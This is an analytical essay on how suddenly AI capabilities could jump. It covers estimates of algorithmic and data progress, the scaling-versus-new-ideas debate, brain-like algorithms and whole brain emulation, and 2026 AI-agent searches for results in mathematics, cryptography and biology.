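This also makes the yearly rate of software progress hard to define. Suppose developers train ever larger models with one fixed design. Their algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year compared with the LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as models grow, but they do not improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% figure counts some of the growth in compute twice.

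An idea of this kind would be more disruptive if it were discovered late. If nobody had thought of the transformer until the largest training runs reached 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its discovery would have been equivalent to a sudden increase in training compute by a factor of about 350, or between three and four years of growth at fivefold a year.

But the growing gain also makes the idea easier to find. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so somebody would probably notice. This is a good reason to doubt that another idea like the transformer has gone unnoticed for long. The argument is weaker for an idea that does worse than existing methods in small models but better in large ones, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues raise. Laboratories usually test ideas on small models first and drop the ones that fail, so such an idea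 could remain undiscovered for years and then bring a large gain when somebody tried it at full size.

### Better data

A rival explanation is that most of the progress came from better data. Epoch AI compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text, material written by experts and text generated by other models. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

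Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They trained models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the two factors would give 44-fold, so the gains overlap somewhat, as they did in the ablations.

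The two results are compatible. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the invention of the transformer, which accounts for most of Gundlach and colleagues' total. Patel and Han also measured test scores instead of loss, and better-chosen training text may improve test scores more than it improves loss.

Which explanation matters more at the frontier may depend on scale. Patel and Han suspect that filtering training data matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Better designs also let developers train very large models without the process breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot show.

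Progress in data can depend on compute too. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. But developers had to train BERT first, and estimates of software progress usually leave out the compute used to do so. The same problem arises whenever developers use a large model to write training text for a smaller one.

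### How fast is software progress?

Published estimates for language models range from less than twofold to twentyfold a year. Epoch AI's essay collects several, including one by Aaron Scher and a later one by Ho and other colleagues. They look like this beside the two experimental results:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, models up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
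| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Not given as a yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Patel and Han's range covers one standard error on either side and reflects only the noise in their own small experiments, while Scher's is an 80% interval that includes personal judgement. The largest estimates come from comparing models that perform equally well but appeared at different times, which can give absurd results when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

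The statistical model used by Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that the laboratories with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, in which case progress could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that all come to roughly 3- or 4-fold a year, and argues that their agreement should not be reassuring because they measure different things. One of them concerns the cost of running models, not of training them.

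Most of these estimates largely leave out reasoning training, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of roughly tenfold on difficult science and mathematics tests. Software progress of several-fold a year therefore seems likely, but nobody knows how much of it would continue if training runs stopped growing.

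### Is scale enough, or does AI need new ideas?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that general methods of search and learning eventually outperform programs with built-in human knowledge, because general methods can use growing amounts of compute. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers kept building in human knowledge because it helped at first. Sutton's argument is about which ideas last, and he did not claim that compute makes ideas unnecessary.

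Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if another idea is better. Neural networks progressed slowly for decades on ordinary processors, then improved quickly once researchers could run them on GPUs. The transformer also fits this account well, because it uses more of a GPU's capacity than the LSTM can. If Hooker is right, better ideas may already exist but look poor because they run slowly on today's chips. The large stock of GPUs would help them little, so their discovery would not cause a sudden jump until somebody built suitable hardware.

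Some prominent researchers think present methods will not reach human-level AI no matter how far developers scale them. Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, predicted in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He argued that models generalise far worse than people, and expected AI that learns as well as a person to arrive within 5 to 20 years.

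LeCun argued throughout 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, and left Meta at the end of the year to found a company working on "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Sutton similarly said in 2025 that language models are a poor example of the bitter lesson because they imitate human text, and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them. Hooker also started a company that year on the bet that ever larger models are the wrong approach.

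Sutskever also argued that a small laboratory can still find something important, because AlexNet needed only two GPUs and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Epoch AI replies that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute than most. But those companies also hire many of the best researchers, so we can't tell from their record how much of their success came from compute.

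On the other side, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Results over the next few months did not strengthen the case for simple scaling. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, came out in February and was widely seen as a disappointment, Transformer reports. It scored 2 points above the ECI trend for models without reasoning training, but o1, released two months earlier, had scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5. GPT-5, released in August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher. Sutskever was right that larger pretraining runs would stop being the main source of gains.

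The new idea also fell short of the fastest progress that people had thought possible. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would raise the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

Models passed that mark later. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 5 hours and 20 minutes. By May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that its tasks could no longer measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, again described models' abilities as getting harder to measure. (How far those abilities speed up AI research is a separate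 question.)

Every model that set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026 was a language model trained to reason. If language models have a ceiling, it is higher than many sceptics expected in early 2025. This is evidence against an early stall, but it does not refute LeCun or Sutskever, whose main complaint is about how models learn. The ECI measures what a finished model can do, and a developer can raise the score by training on vastly more examples than a person ever sees. LeCun and Sutskever both point out that a teenager learns to drive in ten or twenty hours of practice, which suggests that a much more efficient way of learning exists.

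## Could neuroscience supply a breakthrough?

The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts. A single H100 AI chip draws up to 700 watts. According to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, a live conversation with ChatGPT takes at least 100 times as much power as a human brain.

Neuroscience could help close this gap in two ways. Researchers could work out how the brain learns and write a program that learns in the same way. Or they could scan a brain and copy it so closely that the copy works even if nobody understands why.

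### How much computing power does a brain need?

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a person can do. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a method that counts signals. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and on average a spike reaches each one between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each arrival, the total is

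(10¹³ to 10¹⁵) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Physics sets a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP that a computer would need, the computer needs no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith also scaled up from artificial networks that perform some of the functions of the retina or visual cortex, much as Moravec had, but trusted this method less because nobody knows everything that the visual cortex does.

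Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and Carlsmith warned that the experts who agreed to talk may have favoured low estimates.

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at full speed. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one of these chips, which rents for about $3 an hour, is fast enough to match a brain. At the top of the main range, it would take a hundred chips.

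A computer needs enough memory as well as speed. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of almost 1,900 H100s. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he had no room to store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths and had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Chips also have to move data quickly enough to keep their arithmetic units busy, and somebody has to write the software.

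The comparison leaves out learning too. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that computes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets through 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Perhaps the brain learns much more efficiently than Grok 4, perhaps evolution did a lot of the learning in advance, or perhaps 10¹⁵ is simply too low. (Some forecasts of AGI start from figures like these.)

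### What has AI taken from the brain?

Convolution, the method behind AlexNet, is the clearest example of an AI method inspired by neuroscience. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, and other cells that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Fukushima's 1980 network stacked layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell.

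In reinforcement learning, the ideas mostly travelled the other way. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto, drawing on the psychology of animal learning, developed programs that predict future reward and learn from their mistakes. The size of the mistake is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the reward the program expected a moment ago, r is the reward it has just received, V(s′) is what it expects from now on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. At first the neurons fired when a monkey got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead, and they went quiet if the juice failed to arrive. Computer scientists had the formula before anyone recognised it in the brain.

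Recent language models draw very little on neuroscience. Engineers developed attention to improve machine translation, and training still relies on backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight by passing errors backwards through the layers. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, argues that the brain almost certainly uses a different learning rule, and that the more biologically realistic rules researchers have tried don't perform as well as backpropagation on large models.

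The claim that breakthroughs are already in the trend holds for ideas from machine learning, but neuroscience contributed almost nothing to the past decade's growth rates. Those rates are therefore a poor guide to how much a discovery about the brain would add.

### The case for a sudden brain-like algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most developed case that such a discovery would be abrupt. He starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million small units with much the same design. He thinks they all run roughly the same learning algorithm, which people use for vision, speech and physics alike. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them between apes and people. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence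 exists, that nobody has found it, and that language models will never reach general intelligence without it.

He also thinks it would run on very little hardware. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough, even for training, and that training would take a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. That would be 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100s at full speed could do in 23 days. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build AGI, and governments that watched only the large data centres would miss nearly all of them.

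Byrnes expects little warning because a brain-like system would look unimpressive beside a language model until it was nearly finished. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to build up its own understanding, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes estimates that going from an approach that seems irrelevant to AI far beyond human ability would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over at most two years. He adds that once researchers had the main idea, they could draw on about 100,000 existing papers about the details of the brain, a "neuroscience overhang" in addition to the hardware overhang. He thought the new approach would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, between 2030 and 2050.

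To explain why nobody had found the algorithm already, with so much money at stake, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. He noted that a proof can be hard to find and still look elegant once found. He also predicted that language models would be no more useful in the search for the new algorithm than ordinary research tools such as search engines.

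### How strong is that case?

Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that a cruder version would come first, much as Christiano had argued about AI in general. It might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain, so researchers would run it in a large data centre and probably combine it with language models. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He estimates that even in Go, going from a skilled player's level to well beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more compute.

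Evolution can improve a brain only in small steps, and each step generally has to be useful in itself, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many ideas that help separately. But people who copy the finished design may find those ideas in a different order and see little benefit until they have the last one, just as a steam engine rebuilt piece by piece may not move until it is complete.

Memory is a more concrete problem for Byrnes's estimate. A gaming card holds perhaps 32 gigabytes, several thousand times less than it would take to store one byte for each synapse in the brain. His estimate can be right only if most synapses store almost nothing that an AGI would need.

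The longest-running dispute is over how efficiently people learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel reckons that a person has taken in about 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Larger models need less text, so perhaps the brain learns quickly just because it is so large. Patel answers with Chinchilla's scaling law,

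L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If developers have balanced N and D to get the most from their compute, the second term is β/α times the third. Making the model infinitely large removes the second term, and the same loss then takes fewer tokens by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5, far short of the gap between people and models, which Patel estimates at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

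*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the difference to what people already know when they start a task. In one experiment it describes, people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty when researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters. Patel answers part of this well by pointing out that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network, and that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, though they take in far less data.

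The essay is more convincing about compute. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and plans inside it, averaged above the human baseline on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. It did so by computing much more for each moment of experience. Most of the data-saving methods in the essay use extra compute in the same way. Byrnes replied that his low estimate rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only slightly on how little data the brain uses.

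So a much better learning algorithm quite likely exists, but it is much less likely that it would run on one graphics card. This matters for the argument from computing power, because researchers could have found an algorithm that needs only a gaming card in any recent year, and more chips would mainly let them run more copies. If the algorithm needs little data but a great deal of compute, they may be unable to see that it works until they have very large machines, as happened with the transformer.

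Neuroscientists have also been looking for a long time. One reader in the same discussion as Greenblatt replied that experiments on the scale of a brain have only just become affordable. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps a human lifetime's worth, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and should cost around $30,000 by 2030. The reader still did not think this alone justified more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

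### Copying a brain

The second route, whole brain emulation, does not need a theory. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap has three stages: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports their estimate of about a 50% chance of success by 2064.

To scan a brain, technicians cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes, at a resolution of around 15 millionths of a millimetre. Computing power hardly helps with scanning, though the images have to be stored. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they would take up about 500 petabytes (500,000 terabytes) for a whole mouse brain and 1 to 1.4 million petabytes for a human brain, more than 2,000 times as much.

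Image-recognition software then follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, producing a wiring diagram, or connectome. AI has helped most with this step, though people still have to correct places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron. The cost has since fallen to about $100 per neuron for small animals.

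The last stage needs a model of how each neuron behaves. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting level, τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest, and I is the input from other neurons. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. A laptop can simulate an insect's brain this way.

A wiring diagram doesn't include τ, the threshold or the exact strength of each synapse, so modellers have to guess these values or fit them to recordings from living animals. This is a serious gap. Researchers have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but they still have no simulation that behaves like a real worm across a wide range of situations.

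### What can the fly models do?

In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Two models from the same year show how such a map can be useful.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They did not know how the individual neurons and synapses behaved, so they used ordinary AI training to find values that let the network detect motion in video. Its neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. This is a real scientific result, because nobody had trained the network to match those recordings. Michigan Public's *AI met fruit fly, and a better brain model emerged* (2024) described the network as a model that can predict what individual neurons will do. However, it covers only part of one sense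 and describes a typical fly rather than any particular one.

Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons across the fly brain with the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. Experiments on living flies confirmed the model's predictions about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

The most widely publicised work of 2026 was much weaker. In March the company Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and looked for food. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91% accuracy in behaviour from little more than the wiring diagram and Shiu's simple neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes how the caption called a display of flickering dots beside the fly a "simultaneous brain emulation".

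*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, published by the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes brain emulation, explains that programmers had already written the walking and grooming into the virtual body. Shiu's brain model only switched these routines on and off, and even a random signal could have produced movements that looked like a fly's. The flickering dots came from Lappalainen's model, which was not controlling the body. Connecting a brain model to a body and a simulated world was useful engineering, but to show that it had copied a fly, Eon would have to compare the model's activity with a living fly's, neuron by neuron.

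### What is missing for a mouse or a human?

Since 2008 the amount of data that neuroscientists can record from living brains has grown about a hundredfold. They still can't record nearly every neuron at once in any animal. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives the best coverage so far at the level of single neurons, which looks like this beside the progress on wiring:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded |
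|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | All | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | 1% |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | Almost none |

The mouse figure for wiring comes from a map, published in 2025, of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. As Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging the rest of the mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Recording activity in the living brain is harder. Schons thinks that robust recordings of whole brains may come soon for small insects, but for mice perhaps not until late this century, if ever.

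A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so scanning one at the same speed would take almost 300,000 microscope-years. Existing connectomes also lack labels for the molecules at each synapse, and most models leave out hormones, non-neuronal cells and how connections change as an animal learns. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

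The computers needed to run a copy of a human brain, by contrast, nearly exist. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That much computing power is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate, because a copy has to reproduce detail that an efficient program could skip. Fewer than 40,000 H100s would still be enough, and Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million. The connections between chips are currently too slow. A basic human-scale model on about 14,000 chips ran 120 times slower than a real brain. But if somebody had a complete scan and knew how to turn it into a model, the hardware would not delay them for long.

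### Which route could surprise forecasters by 2036?

A working copy of a human brain almost certainly won't appear without warning in that time. Even if AI did all the tracing for free, the microscopes would take years to build and run, and a copy of a whole mouse brain would presumably come first.

A mouse connectome could come sooner than people expect. Proofreading makes up over 95% of the Wellcome cost estimate, and recent AI methods have reduced tracing errors about tenfold. Without proofreading, the project would cost less than a large training run. A complete map of a mammal's cortex might help somebody work out its algorithm, though perhaps not quickly. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor from the 1970s, they could observe every part of the chip and found many patterns in the data, but they could not work out how it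 processes information.

Discovering the brain's learning algorithm is the more plausible route to a sudden breakthrough. It requires an idea rather than many microscopes, and nobody can track how close researchers are to having one. A small group could test it on rented chips. Byrnes's estimate of two years or less from obscurity to superintelligence seems too short, given how much compute the early versions would probably need, but a year or two of unusually fast progress inside one laboratory would be enough to make most forecasts wrong. The decades of failed attempts are a reason to keep the probability low in any one year. They are weaker evidence about the next ten years than they look, because for most of those decades nobody could afford to train a network with as much compute as a brain uses while growing up.

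## Can computing power buy discoveries directly?

AI laboratories have mostly used compute to train larger models and run experiments. In 2026 they also began using large amounts of compute on open research problems, running many copies of a trained model until some found an answer. If this works as well for learning algorithms as it has for mathematics, a company could search for a missing idea by adding computers.

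### Three searches from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set a new internal model to work on this and the other open Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each, on 1 September. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents (copies of the model that could run code and message each other) had proved that such a flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

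OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them that solution, and used its coding tool, Codex, to pool the most useful insights from each group. The idea of using an outside force came from humans. Scientific American traces it to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who saw a way to break the equations with this term, which most experts left out. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI says it saw none of that work before its release.

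The search was cheap compared with training a model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison estimates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. If the internal model uses a trillion weights for each token, writing the Navier–Stokes tokens took 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The Colossus 2 site could run about 550 such searches at once with a model of that size, or perhaps 60 if each agent needed a lot of memory.

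OpenAI's spending produced a discovery, but OpenAI hadn't picked which one in advance. It tried every open Millennium problem and then concentrated on the most promising. It's also hard to tell how much of the result came from the 10,000 agents and how much from the better model, especially since OpenAI upgraded the model partway through.

The second search was much smaller. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack reduces the work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to about 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold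 reduction. One agent had dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but a second kept working on it and found a way to use it. Nobody has disputed the credit, though the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics.

The third search was in biology. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). They were looking for unknown systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One has a pattern of DNA repeats like that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic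 says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave only high-level direction. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a University of Copenhagen biologist, says the finding matches work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

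### Why cheap checks matter

In each search, agents generated many candidates, eliminated most of them with tests, and built on the survivors. Suppose it costs g to generate a candidate and c to check it, and one candidate in N is right. The search then costs about

N × (g + c)

If N is 10,000 and g is $10, an automatic check that costs ten cents per candidate brings the total to $101,000. If a specialist has to spend $1,000 worth of time on each candidate instead, the total is $10.1 million, and even free computing power would reduce it by only 1%. A cheap first test that eliminates 99% of the candidates without losing the right one would leave the specialist only 100 to check and cut the total to about $200,000.

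Checking partial progress saves even more. Suppose an answer requires five ideas, and each guess at one of them has a 1% chance of being right. If a search can test only the complete answer, it needs about 100⁵ tries, or ten billion. If the search can confirm each idea before looking for the next, it needs about 500.

Anthropic's second result in cryptography could not be checked quickly. Mythos Preview also attacked a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that was weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. It found a method 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, and the search again cost about $100,000. But even the improved attack is far too slow to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking that it was correct. Researchers could check the HAWK attack by running it, because it breaks a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours.

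| Result | Time to find | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | 88 hours | 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it |
| HAWK attack | 60 hours, including the check | Running the attack |
| Attack on weakened AES | About a week | Nearly a month of work by two researchers |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system | 21 hours | Function still unknown in early October |

Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but that is much less work than checking thousands of steps.

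In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR looked for faster progress across whole fields. It found that the discovery of software flaws had sped up sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. METR also found that mathematics had probably sped up somewhat. Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) had found no sign that research papers contained more results than before, but it came out before most of the year's famous proofs.

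### Does machine learning have cheap checks?

Many problems in machine learning have solutions that can be scored automatically. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and starts the next round of changes from the best ones. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made that part of Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's forthcoming AI chips. These savings are small. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a 1% gain equals about two days of growth.

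The NanoGPT speed contest allows a direct comparison with people. Contestants train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. In April 2026 METR examined the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Those records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One agent discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate improvements that imported or adapted existing ideas. The best human contribution was Muon, a new method for adjusting weights during training, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. But most human records were fairly shallow too, and shallow and moderate ideas accounted for 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. Four cases are too few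 to show that agents' ideas are less original than people's, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed or how much compute they took.

METR's August survey found no clear acceleration in any of seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the NanoGPT contest, the chess program Stockfish and an image-recognition contest. This suggests that cheap checks are not enough to speed up progress, since a record NanoGPT run costs about 60 cents at $3 per chip-hour. METR called the result somewhat of a puzzle. People may have spent far less on these searches than on finding software flaws, or the remaining improvements may be harder for language models to find. Laboratories may also be keeping their best results secret. OpenAI has described one internal case in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made token generation over 15% more efficient.

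Results from a small model may also not hold for a large one. A search that tests ideas on small models would undervalue one like Chinchilla's recipe, whose benefit grows with scale. Agents could instead measure how an idea's advantage grows across several model sizes, but extrapolating to larger models greatly magnifies small measurement errors. The most reliable check is a full-sized run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

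### Does the new result on matrix multiplication make training cheaper?

Nearly all the arithmetic in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, but other methods need fewer when n is very large. Mathematicians lowered the exponent from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3713 in 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released a proof that no method can do better (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026).

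This almost certainly does not lower the cost of real training. The exponent describes how the number of steps grows, but leaves out the constant in front:

steps = K × n^2.25

The matrices in a large language model are roughly 10,000 numbers across. At that size n³ is 1,000 times n^2.25, so the new method is slower if its K is more than 1,000 times that of the ordinary method. The record-setting methods of recent decades have such large constants that they would help only with matrices too big for any computer. AI chips also have circuits designed for the ordinary method, and cleverer methods often move more data or make larger rounding errors. AlphaEvolve's improvement was much smaller, but it saved money because it sped up multiplications that Google performs.

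The new exponent of 2.25 is also an example of sudden progress. From 2010 to 2024 the record fell by only 0.0024. At that rate, reaching 2.25 would have taken about 700 years, though at the average rate since 1969 it would have taken about 15 years.

### Does neuroscience have cheap checks?

More computing power mostly doesn't produce discoveries directly. To find out whether the brain uses a particular algorithm, for example, researchers usually have to experiment on living animals. Protein design illustrates how AI can help when the test happens in a laboratory. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed 1,320 small proteins to bind to 15 target molecules. Outside laboratories made and tested them, and 354 (27%) worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. The higher success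 rate reduced the number of tests per success from between seven and ten to fewer than four, but each round of testing still took weeks.

Some of the checking in neuroscience could be automatic. Agents could compare thousands of candidate models with existing recordings, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with their model of the fly's visual system. For most of the brain, though, there are few recordings.

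Developers can run an algorithm to see whether it learns well, and they don't need animal experiments to confirm that the brain uses it. But Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete. If so, the search would resemble the example in which five ideas can't be checked separately, and even millions of agents might make little progress.

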